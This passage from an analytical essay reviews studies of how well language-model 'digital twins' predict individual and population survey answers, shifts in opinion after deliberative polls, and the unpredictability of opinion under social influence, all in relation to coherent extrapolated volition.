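On scales with several points, inexact predictions can also score high. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, Peng and colleagues score the prediction at 0.833 out of 1. Random answers scored 0.629 in their studies, so the difference between a twin's score and 0.629 is more informative than the score itself.

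Correlations can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate them across questions. A twin that gives honesty a high rating and enjoyment of paying tax a low one, as most people would, will give answers that correlate with almost anyone's. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each participant. Peng's team instead calculated them across participants for each question, so that predicting the usual answer didn't help, and got a much lower figure, 0.197 on average.

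The predictions in the Park study probably do reflect some differences between individuals. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a later version of the study, in which relative accuracy on the General Social Survey was 83% with the interviews and 74% with demographic facts alone. But the study did not report how well the average answer would have done, and some of this large gain could have come from better predictions of what people in general say. Park's team also hasn't released the data publicly, and Peng and colleagues could not tell how much the interviews had already covered the topics of the test questions.

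Judging how well a model predicts individuals requires comparing it with a baseline that predicts the average answer for everyone, and few researchers have done this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Of these, 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked how answers were distributed, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six reported how accurate the baseline would have been.

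Peng and colleagues' comparison shows that a model can be almost as accurate without any personal information as with a detailed profile. Their full profiles contained a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Twins with these profiles had an average accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, sex, education and political party, scored 0.746, a difference well within chance. A model with no personal information scored 0.734.

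The correlation across participants rose from 0.145 with the demographic facts to 0.197 with the full profile. So the extra answers gave the model some information about individuals, but the accuracy score was too coarse to show it. Still, two and a half hours of a person's answers added surprisingly little to what a model could guess from a short demographic description.

### How much is there to predict?

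If people answered mostly at random, as Philip Converse suspected of many American voters, weak individual predictions would be unavoidable. Researchers can check this with Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable across the two occasions and 38.8% was noise. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan found a similar share of unstable responses on prominent American political issues.

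The 61.2% may slightly overstate how settled people's opinions are, since some people could have remembered their first answers, and an opinion that lasts four weeks may not last four years. But the twins explained only 5.3% of the variance, so most of what they missed could have been predicted.

Of the stable part's 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 came from patterns specific to particular questions, such as supporting a carbon tax more than most people do but nuclear power less. The other 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers to every question. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

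Forecasters often won't have a person's earlier answer to the same question, which is an unusually good clue. Ahn and colleagues therefore also tried ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that weights each fact in a profile. They took the facts from the records used to build the profiles, and set the weights according to how those facts related to other participants' answers to the question. The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with the model's 5.28%, and 9.00% in Peng and colleagues' studies, compared with 4.44%.

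Individuals are therefore more predictable than current models' results suggest. The regression predicted them better than the language model did from the same facts about each person, so part of the apparent irreducible error is what Lundberg and colleagues, writing about the Fragile Families data, called learning error. Even with an advantage that the language model lacked, the regression left about three-quarters of the stable variance unexplained. The profiles may not contain the information needed to explain the rest, or extracting it may require a better method.

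How well a model predicts people's answers depends heavily on the subject of the question. On ten questions about which policies people supported, the model recovered question-specific signal accounting for 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside the policy task, the figure was 0.4%, even though people's answers to both sets contained a similar amount of stable question-specific signal. This is mildly encouraging for predicting values, since political opinions are correlated in ways that a model can detect from a profile.

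Kinzinger and Hartmann got the best individual predictions of these studies. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 questions they held back. The best model for telling people apart reached an average correlation of 0.590 across participants, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. Longer profiles also helped, raising the correlation for one version of the twins from 0.265 with basic demographic facts to 0.504 with all the available answers.

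But only seven of the 183 test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Far more were about migration, housing, jobs and income. These facts are related, so knowing someone's hours of work helps a good deal in predicting their earnings. The researchers also chose the test questions at random from the same large pool as the profile questions, so a twin's profile often included answers to related questions. The result shows that a model can use a long personal record when the record is relevant to the question, but it is weak evidence of how well the same model would predict somebody's moral opinions.

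### How close are the predicted averages?

Weak predictions of individuals don't directly undermine Yudkowsky's suggestion about populations, and predictions of averages at first look much better. Across 133 questions from Peng and colleagues' studies, the correlation between the twins' average answer and the human average was 0.774.

A correlation of 0.774 means that the model predicts well which questions get high answers and which get low ones. It does not measure the size of the errors, since predictions exactly 20 points too high on every question would have a correlation of 1. The twins' averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 8.6 points out of 100, and in Twin-2K-500 the typical error was 11.5 points. The interval in the 2004 essay allows an error of only two points in either direction. Its points are shares of a population rather than positions on an answer scale, but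 the two are equivalent for a yes-or-no question.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. On a yes-or-no question where 80% truly agree, this difference is 14 percentage points. The researchers calculate that the twins' average is about as accurate as asking ten people. The essay's interval requires asking about 2,650 people.

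The twins still predicted populations more accurately than individuals. On the same 133 questions, their predictions of individual answers were off by about 24 points on average, nearly three times their typical error for the average answer. But about 800 people had answered each question, so if the errors for different people had been independent and centred on zero, averaging would have reduced the error to less than one point. Most of the error in the predicted averages was therefore shared across people, and adding more twins would not remove it.

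The twins' answers also vary less than people's answers do. For a typical question, the predictions had 63% of the spread of the human answers in Peng and colleagues' studies, 58% in Twin-2K-500 and 49% in SocSci210. However, GPT-3's predictions for the four ANES questions had almost the full human spread.

A model that underestimates how much people's views vary can mispredict population shares even if it gets the average right. Suppose support for a proposal follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone above 50 would vote for it. The proposal would get 69% of the vote. A model with the correct average but only 63% of that standard deviation would predict 79%. This makes the population look more united than it is, which is a particularly bad mistake for a system that acts where people agree.

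Experiments also test whether models can predict how people behave in general. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used 12 behavioural experiments from Twin-2K-500, each of which compares people in two conditions. In the framing experiment, which tests whether the description of a choice affects what people choose, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for humans and 0.94 for their digital twins, a successful replication by the usual standard. But after Wang and colleagues removed the average for each condition, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003, so the twins provided essentially no information about who was more or less likely than others to choose an option.

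The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, excluding the Allais experiment, where Wang and colleagues could not calculate one because the twins all gave the same answer. Twins that contain so little information about individuals can't replace many human participants. Even in the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, unlimited twins could reduce the variance of an estimate by at most 6.7%, which is not enough to compensate for recruiting only 90% of the planned participants.

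For a population forecast, the effects themselves matter more, and the twins did not reproduce them reliably. In four of the 12 experiments, the twins' effect had the wrong sign. In one of these, the sunk-cost experiment, which tested whether past spending influences a decision, the human effect was −0.62 standard deviations and the twins' was +0.91. The twins' effect was within 25% of the human effect in only two experiments, one on framing and one on the prices at which people would buy or sell something. Most of these experiments are famous and were probably described in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier.

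### Newer models and further training

Most of these results come from GPT-4.1 or its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. Newer models aren't clearly better at telling people apart. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-5 explained 2.19% of the variance in deviations and Gemini 3 Pro 2.81%. GPT-4.1 explained 3.05% at its default setting and 4.44% at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers.

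Models seem to be improving faster at predicting population averages than at predicting individuals. Wang and colleagues tested six models on a survey of how American Democrats and Republicans see each other. Each side overestimated the other's hostility, by between 24 and 38 points on the survey's four measures. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of these gaps were off by 44.8 points on average, GPT-5.4's by 23.3, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 15.8. An error of 15.8 points is still large, since the real gaps average about 30. The correlation with individual answers changed little, from 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 for GPT-5.4. It was 0.187 for Qwen3.8-27B, so the model with the best averages was not the best at telling people apart.

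Personal information seems to help with predicting populations as well as individuals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used information from before 2023 to test how well models could predict the 2023 answers of 500 members of a Dutch panel that surveys the same households repeatedly. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly. Given a person's background, a summary of their earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full, it matched 53.1%. The best result was 53.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash.

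The distribution of answers improved more noticeably. The distance between GPT-5.4's distribution of answers and the human one fell from 0.530 to 0.306 on a standard measure where zero means they are identical. Background facts alone, such as age, income and household type, accounted for about two-thirds of that improvement. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's conjecture about very crude models of people. However, the models did best on questions where people's answers varied little, and worst on subjective questions and people with unusual patterns of answers.

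GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and its successors may do better. Errors in predicted averages can also shrink without a better model. Statistical methods can use a sample of real answers to correct a model's predictions and give valid confidence intervals, but only for questions that some people have answered.

Another approach is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers to the original Twin-2K-500 questions and then tested it on their new studies. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the predictions did not become more like the answers of the people they were supposed to represent. Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific signal as before. The typical error in its averages also rose from 8.6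 points to 20.3, though two other versions of the fine-tuned model raised it by only about one or two points.

A model fine-tuned on 170 of the 210 studies in SocSci210 predicted those studies much better than the 40 that were held back. On the studies it had trained on, the correlation between its averages and the human ones was 0.905, and it explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations. On the 40 new studies, the correlation fell to 0.496 and the variance explained to 0.73%. A second version, trained by a different method, explained 1.83% on the new studies, about the same as the 1.77% that GPT-4o-mini explained with no such training. The results for the new studies are the better guide to how well a model would predict the public's answer to a question nobody has asked them before.

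## Can models predict what a population would think if it knew more?

To extrapolate someone's volition, a forecaster has to predict an opinion the person doesn't hold yet. The forecaster has to know what people think now and how new information would change it, and a mistake about either carries into the forecast. Digital twins already miss the average of present opinions by about ten points out of 100. Political scientists have used ordinary surveys to study the effect of information since long before language models existed.

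### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Political scientists have tried to answer this by comparing people who know a lot about politics with otherwise similar people who know little. They treat the difference in opinion as the effect of knowledge, then calculate what the whole population would say if everyone were well informed. Larry Bartels applied this method to voting in *Uninformed votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens later used versions of it to study opinions about policy.

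1. Survey a random sample, recording each person's opinion, their background (age, income, religion and so on) and a score for political knowledge between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a statistical model of how opinion varies with background and knowledge together.
3. Set everyone's knowledge score to 1, leave their backgrounds alone, and recalculate each person's probability of holding the opinion.
4. Average those probabilities to get the informed population share.

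For a choice between two options, the model in the second step can take the form

$$P(\text{yes}_i)=\Phi\big(\beta\cdot x_i+k_i\,(\gamma\cdot x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ lists person $i$'s background facts, $k_i$ is their knowledge score, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. The weights $\beta$ describe how background relates to opinion among people with a score of 0, and $\gamma$ describes how knowledge changes that relationship. Knowledge can therefore move farmers one way and teachers the other.

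Suppose half a population are teachers and half are farmers. Among the well informed, 70% of teachers and 30% of farmers support some proposal. Among the poorly informed, 50% of each group do. If 60% of teachers but only 20% of farmers are well informed, a survey will find 62% support among teachers and 46% among farmers, or 54% overall. The method predicts that if everyone were well informed, support would be 70% among teachers and 30% among farmers, or 50% overall. Support rises by 8 points among teachers and falls by 16 among farmers, so overall support falls by only 4.

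Bartels used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to model how people would have voted with full information. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's estimate for the same voter with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out in the total, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. Bartels later summarized the result in *How smart is the American voter?* by saying that people's votes fell about halfway between their fully informed choices and a coin flip.

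For incumbents, about half of the typical individual difference remained in the total. If individual errors had been independent, almost nothing would have remained. An error of almost five points is more than twice what the 2004 essay's interval allows, so present opinion can be too far from informed opinion to substitute for it.

The method's main weakness is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways the survey doesn't record. Suppose people who distrust politicians stop following the news and also vote against incumbents. If the survey has no question about distrust, the model will predict that people would be more likely to vote for incumbents if they learned about politics, although a course in politics might not have that effect on a distrustful person. Opinions can also lead to knowledge, as when someone who loves wetlands reads up on wetland law. Both problems produce shared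 error, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

The regression treats people as "fully informed" when they match the best-informed respondents on a survey's knowledge scale. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice. That is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate. The regression falls short of it because even the best-informed respondents have not lived out both sides of a choice.

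### Informing people and asking again

A more direct approach is to give people the information and see what they think afterwards. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for this purpose in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The organisers poll a random sample on a set of policies, then give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the original questions again. Because the same people answer both times, the comparison doesn't depend on finding an uninformed person who resembles an informed one.

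Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied the regression method and the deliberative poll to the same sample. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of prominent policies. This supports the idea that informed and uninformed opinion differ, but the two methods could still give different estimates of informed opinion on a particular question.

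A deliberative poll is the closest available check on an extrapolation, though it covers only part of what Yudkowsky described. Participants learn more and have a few days to think and talk to one another, whereas growing up together would take years. The procedure also doesn't turn them into the people they wish they were, so someone who arrives hating another person may learn more about tax policy without losing that hatred.

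Some of the change in a deliberative poll would happen without deliberation, because people's answers shift when they retake a survey. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of deliberating from the effect of retaking the survey, using large online deliberative polls from 2022 and 2023 with control groups who only took the surveys. The controls' answers consistently moved closer together, while the deliberators' answers converged on some questions and spread out on others.

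Goyal and colleagues also ranked participants by their answers to each question, before and after deliberation. Deliberation changed the ranking more than retaking the survey did on 97% of the questions in the 2022 event and 93% in the 2023 one. This makes individuals harder to predict, because a person's current rank becomes a worse guide to their later one. It affects forecasts of the population's average less, because the average stays the same when two people swap answers.

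### America in One Room

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in 2019, brought together 526 registered voters to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago recruited them from a random sample of addresses. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in moderated small groups and attended sessions with competing experts.

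*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports how participants' views of their political opponents changed. Participants rated their agreement with five statements about the other side on a scale from 0 to 10. Average agreement that the other side's supporters are not thinking clearly fell from 6.03 to 4.61, while agreement that they have good reasons for their views rose from 5.02 to 6.02. Average agreement with each of the other three statements, all unflattering, fell by 0.35 or less.

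Disagreement about policy between the parties also shrank. Across four American deliberative polls, including this one, Hewitt and colleagues found that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on the same kind of scale. But Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation in which about as many reported an increase in polarisation as a decrease.

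Individual participants' answers changed much more than most of the averages did. In America in One Room, a person's answer to a policy question changed by about two points on average, up or down. Part of this change was ordinary inconsistency, and much of it cancelled out across participants.

Even a real deliberative poll of this size could not confirm the interval in the 2004 essay. If we treat the 526 participants as a simple random sample, the margin of error for a share near 80% is about 4.5 points at 99% confidence.

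### Five models read the briefings

Wali and Tayyab tested whether language models could predict the changes. They built a digital twin of each participant from 13 demographic facts, such as party, age, race and income, and questioned it first without the briefing materials in the prompt and then with them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated all 526 participants, and three other models simulated 100 each.

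On the five statements about the other side, the human average moved by −0.21, which Wali and Tayyab treat as a fall in hostility. GPT-5.1's average moved by +0.50, and it moved in the wrong direction whether the model was playing Democrats, Republicans or independents. Three models moved in the right direction but five to seven times as far as the humans: Gemini 2.0 Flash (−1.36), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (−1.04) and Llama 3.3 70B (−1.42). DeepSeek V3 hardly moved (+0.02).

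| Statement about the other side | Change in people | Change in GPT-5.1 | Change in Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

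The human figure of −0.21 understates how much people softened. Four of the statements are hostile and the fifth, about good reasons, is friendly, but the average includes it without reversing its score, so growing respect for opponents' reasons counts as growing hostility. With that item reversed, the human change is −0.62 and Gemini's is −1.31, about twice as large instead of six or seven times. The ratios for Claude and Llama would probably shrink too. GPT-5.1's change is still in the wrong direction, at +0.53.

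A useful baseline is to take the participants' average answers from before the event and predict that they won't change. That prediction would have been off by about 0.6 points per statement. Both models did worse on these questions. After reading the briefings, GPT-5.1 was off by about 1.2 points and Gemini by about 1.4.

The models' answers also changed partly because text was added to the prompt, whatever its subject. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects like pasta and chess, both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile. Such articles presumably wouldn't make people less hostile to their political opponents. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility, which seems right, but the result also means that comparing a model's answers before and after a briefing doesn't measure the effect of the information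 alone.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. The original questions referred to "those people". When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party instead and excluded independents, Gemini's change shrank from −1.36 to −0.34. When they named the persona's own party, Gemini became 0.42 points more critical of it on the same hostile-leaning scale, while GPT-5.1 moved by −1.09. They attribute the pattern to models relying on stereotypes of partisans instead of working through the briefing, but acknowledge that outputs alone can't establish the mechanism.

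GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions than on questions about political opponents. It moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47 policy questions and on four of the five about opponents, so political hostility may be an unusually hard case.

The comparison also puts the models at some disadvantage, because they only read briefings, while the humans spent days talking with the people the hostile statements describe. When Wali and Tayyab added simulated discussion, GPT-5.1's error fell from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled. They ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, turned off step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it, and required a single number as the answer. Newer models, or the same models with step-by-step reasoning, might do better.

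### Six models and a Korean nuclear debate

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in South Korea with six models, including the newer GPT-6-sol from OpenAI and Claude-Haiku-5.5 from Anthropic, and the older GPT-4.1-mini. Each model first played 640 fictional Koreans and answered eight policy questions from national surveys. The simulated results differed from the real shares by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. For example, almost every Korean played by GPT-6-sol preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents.

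Jang and colleagues then put the simulated Koreans into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of discussion. After each round, they asked every agent privately which side it favoured. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, depending on the question. Models from other families judged the exchanges to be respectful and increasingly responsive.

The rooms ended with nearly the same results when the agents had no discussion. In this control condition, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was less than half an agent per room. Discussion had some effect on individual rooms, mostly on the question that had most divided the personas.

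Reminding agents of their starting position had a far larger effect. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides when the prompt left that position out, but almost none did when one line of the first prompt stated it. A real person might become more stubborn after declaring a view in public, but hardly to that degree.

To compare their simulations with real deliberation, Jang and colleagues used a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a final three-day session. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from respondents' records in the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each agent had its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.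 The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments instead of the study materials, then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six.

The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
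| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Their final errors ranged from 10 to 29 points. Combining the models would not help much, because they all underestimated support for resuming. Their average was 41.5%, nearly 18 points too low. Claude-Haiku-5.5 started close to the panel but moved 17 points in the wrong direction after reading the summaries, so predicting present opinion well did not guarantee predicting informed opinion well.

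The models could predict some differences in opinion about Korean politics. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points before receiving information, the models correctly identified the more favourable group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. They were much worse at predicting the level of support, and their estimates of the share of each group in favour were off by between 10 and 32 points on average.

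Jang and colleagues also varied the source of an opposing argument. When they attributed it to another participant, 18% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. When they presented the same argument as the agent's own previous statement, 93% did. The agents' weaker response to other participants may be one reason why discussion and monologue gave such similar results, and it would be a serious defect in any system that had to predict how people grow up together.

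Telling the agents their respondents' real initial answers brought the final shares closer to the panel's, but they were still 5 to 16 points too low. Most of the improvement came from agents adopting the side they were told their respondents had initially taken, including many agents that had favored the other side after reading the summaries.

As in America in One Room, predicting no change would have beaten every model. The split between supporters and opponents moved by only 2.2 points. But this baseline works only for people who had already chosen a side. The undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel. To predict this rise, a forecaster would have had to guess that the undecided would divide in roughly the same way as everyone else, which happened to be true.

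The simulation left out much of the real event. The agents got summaries of about 340 Korean characters per side, and they had no experts to question and no moderators. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning. Each agent had only five facts about the person it represented, too few to represent much of what that person would bring to three days of argument.

### Do people respond to information in a regular way?

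Hewitt and colleagues found evidence of a regular pattern for models to predict, which makes it less likely that the models failed for lack of one. Their experiment used language models to inform real people instead of imitating them. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models, either about one of 12 topics from earlier deliberative polls or, for a control group, about travel. The topics covered 65 policy proposals, and the conversations about them lasted ten minutes on average.

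People's average views tended to shift in the same directions as the views of the deliberative polls' participants had shifted up to several years earlier. The association was statistically significant for both the American political questions and a set of questions about chatbots, and the control group showed no association. So information seems to affect a population somewhat predictably, even when the people and the source of the information are different, but that doesn't mean the effects can be predicted to within two points. The conversations didn't narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that some effects of deliberation depend on more than information, perhaps on meeting the other side.

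A forecaster could use this regularity without asking a chatbot to role-play participants. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run over 150 deliberative polls. A researcher could train a model on the changes in opinion in most of them and test it on the rest, much as the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge set aside half their families for testing. Neither Wali and Tayyab nor Jang and colleagues trained their models on how people's opinions had changed, so their results are evidence against substituting off-the-shelf chatbots for a deliberating public, but only weak evidence about what a purpose-built system could do.

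Wali and Tayyab suggest a smaller fix: running a small deliberative poll on the subject and using the results to scale down a model's exaggerated predictions of opinion change. This could work for a model that gets the direction right, but not for questions on which nobody has deliberated. A purpose-built system would eventually face a similar limit, because its forecasts of longer reflection would depend on the untested assumption that later changes resemble those of the first few days.

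## Is there a definite answer to predict when people influence each other?

A few days of discussion can change the views of a random sample of voters. Coherent extrapolated volition predicts the wishes of people who would have had years of discussion, because the 2004 essay describes it as what humanity would want if it "had grown up farther together". These people would have argued with, taught and copied one another, so their final views would not be independent. Two groups that began with identical members could reach opposite conclusions because different people happened to speak first. A forecaster who knew everything about the members at the start might still be unable to predict what share would end up agreeing.

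### From independent choices to copying

Suppose everyone on Earth ends up with either view A or view B, and each person is equally likely to reach either. If people decide independently, the share holding A will be almost exactly 50%. Among eight billion people, the typical deviation from an even split is only about 45,000 people. If one person decides first and everyone else follows, the share will be 0% or 100%, and predicting it is as hard as predicting that one person's choice.

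The Pólya urn, which mathematicians first proposed as a model of contagion, lies between these extremes. Each newcomer copies one earlier person, chosen at random. If one of the first two people holds A and the other holds B, the third is equally likely to choose either view. If the third chooses A, two of the three hold A, so the fourth has a two-thirds chance of choosing A. The chance that both newcomers choose A is therefore $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. The chance that both choose B is also a third, which leaves a third for one of each.

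The same pattern holds for any number of newcomers. If $n$ people arrive and $k$ of them choose A, the probability of any particular order of choices is

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

The denominator is the product of the number of people available to copy at each step, which rises by one each time whatever anyone chooses. The numerator is the product of the number who already hold the chosen view at each step, and its factors are the same in every order with $k$ choices of A. There are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such orders, so the probability of exactly $k$ choices of A is $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$, which makes all final shares equally likely.

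In any single run, the share fluctuates at first and then settles, because each newcomer changes it less as the crowd grows. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) plots five runs of a thousand steps, which flatten out at five different levels. Someone living in one of those runs would see a stable split of opinion and might look for a deep reason behind it. A forecaster at the start could say only that the share had a 4% chance of settling between 78% and 82%. In the variance formula for a population share, the average correlation between people is one-third, so eight billion people give an effective sample size of three.

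A slightly different strength of influence changes this result. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes versions in which a view's pull is not proportional to the number of people who hold it. If the pull grows with the square of that number, everyone after some point chooses the same view. If it grows with the square root, the two views end up with equal shares, so the forecaster has a definite answer again.

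Copying also adds less uncertainty if many people form their own opinions before it starts. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the general result that the final share follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers. If $n_0$ people start with a share $m$ in favour, the final share has a mean of $m$ and a variance of $m(1-m)/(n_0+1)$. The 2004 essay's interval, from 78% to 82% with 99% confidence, therefore requires about 2,650 people with independent opinions before copying begins, say 2,120 in favour and 530 against. A poll would need the same number of respondents. If the forecaster also has to predict those first opinions, and gives each person an independent 80% chance of being in favour, the number of people required roughly doubles.

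Less precise forecasts need far fewer independent opinions. If 80 people start in favour and 20 against, the 99% interval for the share who would agree runs from about 69% to 89%. That is too wide for a claim about two percentage points, but the forecaster could still say with 99% confidence that at least two-thirds would agree.

On familiar questions, humanity has many more than 2,650 independent opinions. If eight billion people had each made up their minds, and each then adopted the view of someone chosen at random, a thousand times over, the share holding a given view would typically drift by only 0.014 percentage points. The effective sample size can be much smaller when few people have thought about a question, or when everyone listens to the same few. If the whole world takes its view from a hundred people, it is at most about a hundred. It is probably also small for the question of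 how to design a process for setting an AI's values, since hardly anyone has an opinion about that yet.

### Parallel music markets

We can observe history only once, so we can't count how often it would have turned out differently. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running several copies of a small music market. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with teenagers and young adults, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song in every world started with no downloads.

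The team ran the experiment twice between October 2004 and March 2005, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

A song's success in a world was its share of all downloads there, and its unpredictability was the average difference in that share between pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance even without influence. To measure this chance difference, the researchers split the group that saw no download counts into two random halves, and repeated this a thousand times. In both experiments the worlds differed more than the halves did, and the ranked list increased the unpredictability further. Songs that did best among people choosing alone rarely did badly,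 and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

Because the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of listeners, Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove the unpredictability. This makes the problem harder than the one in the Fragile Families Challenge, where knowing about Charles's basement would have improved the prediction of his grades. However, the worlds were very small. In the first experiment, the average song got about 17 downloads per world, so a few early downloads could make a large difference.

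### Parties that swap sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, applied the same design to politics. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments and asked them whether they agreed with up to 20 statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers, cryptocurrencies and great books. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find some on which people had few settled opinions. In two of the ten worlds in each experiment, participants answered without seeing anyone else's answers. In the other eight, they saw which party had been more likely to agree so far, but not by how much.

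In the first experiment, influence widened the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap in agreement was 29 percentage points with influence and about 10 without it. But the side each party took varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats agreed more often than Republicans in some worlds and less often in others. The parties had swapped sides in 49% of comparisons between two worlds, about as often as chance would produce. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while in four others the reverse was true.

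The first few people to answer had a large effect. The gap between the parties among the first ten participants correlated at 0.67 with the gap among later participants. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the later gap less well. The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The second experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before giving their own opinions, participants also had to choose an explanation for their party's position. Influence was weaker, and the worlds without influence became a better guide than the first ten participants, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.42. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks drew people's attention to the statements and away from the trend. This is mildly encouraging for an extrapolation that gives people more time to think, although choosing one of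 three explanations takes very little reflection.

Parties can swap positions without changing the total level of agreement, so the swaps don't show that the total was unpredictable. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans agree with a statement in one world, and the figures are reversed in another. With equal numbers in each party, the total is 50% in both. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that groups are unpredictable than that whole populations are, and is compatible with Yudkowsky's suggestion that a total might be easier to predict than its parts. But coherence in his sense also depends on how strongly opponents object, and people may object more strongly to something the other party has adopted.

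### Do early accidents correct themselves?

Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed their results much. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the music data and disagreed. He found that mismatches between a song's popularity and its quality had largely corrected themselves during the experiments, and that the correction seemed to be continuing when they ended. He used "higher quality" to mean only that at least half of people would choose one option over the other when others' choices didn't favour either.

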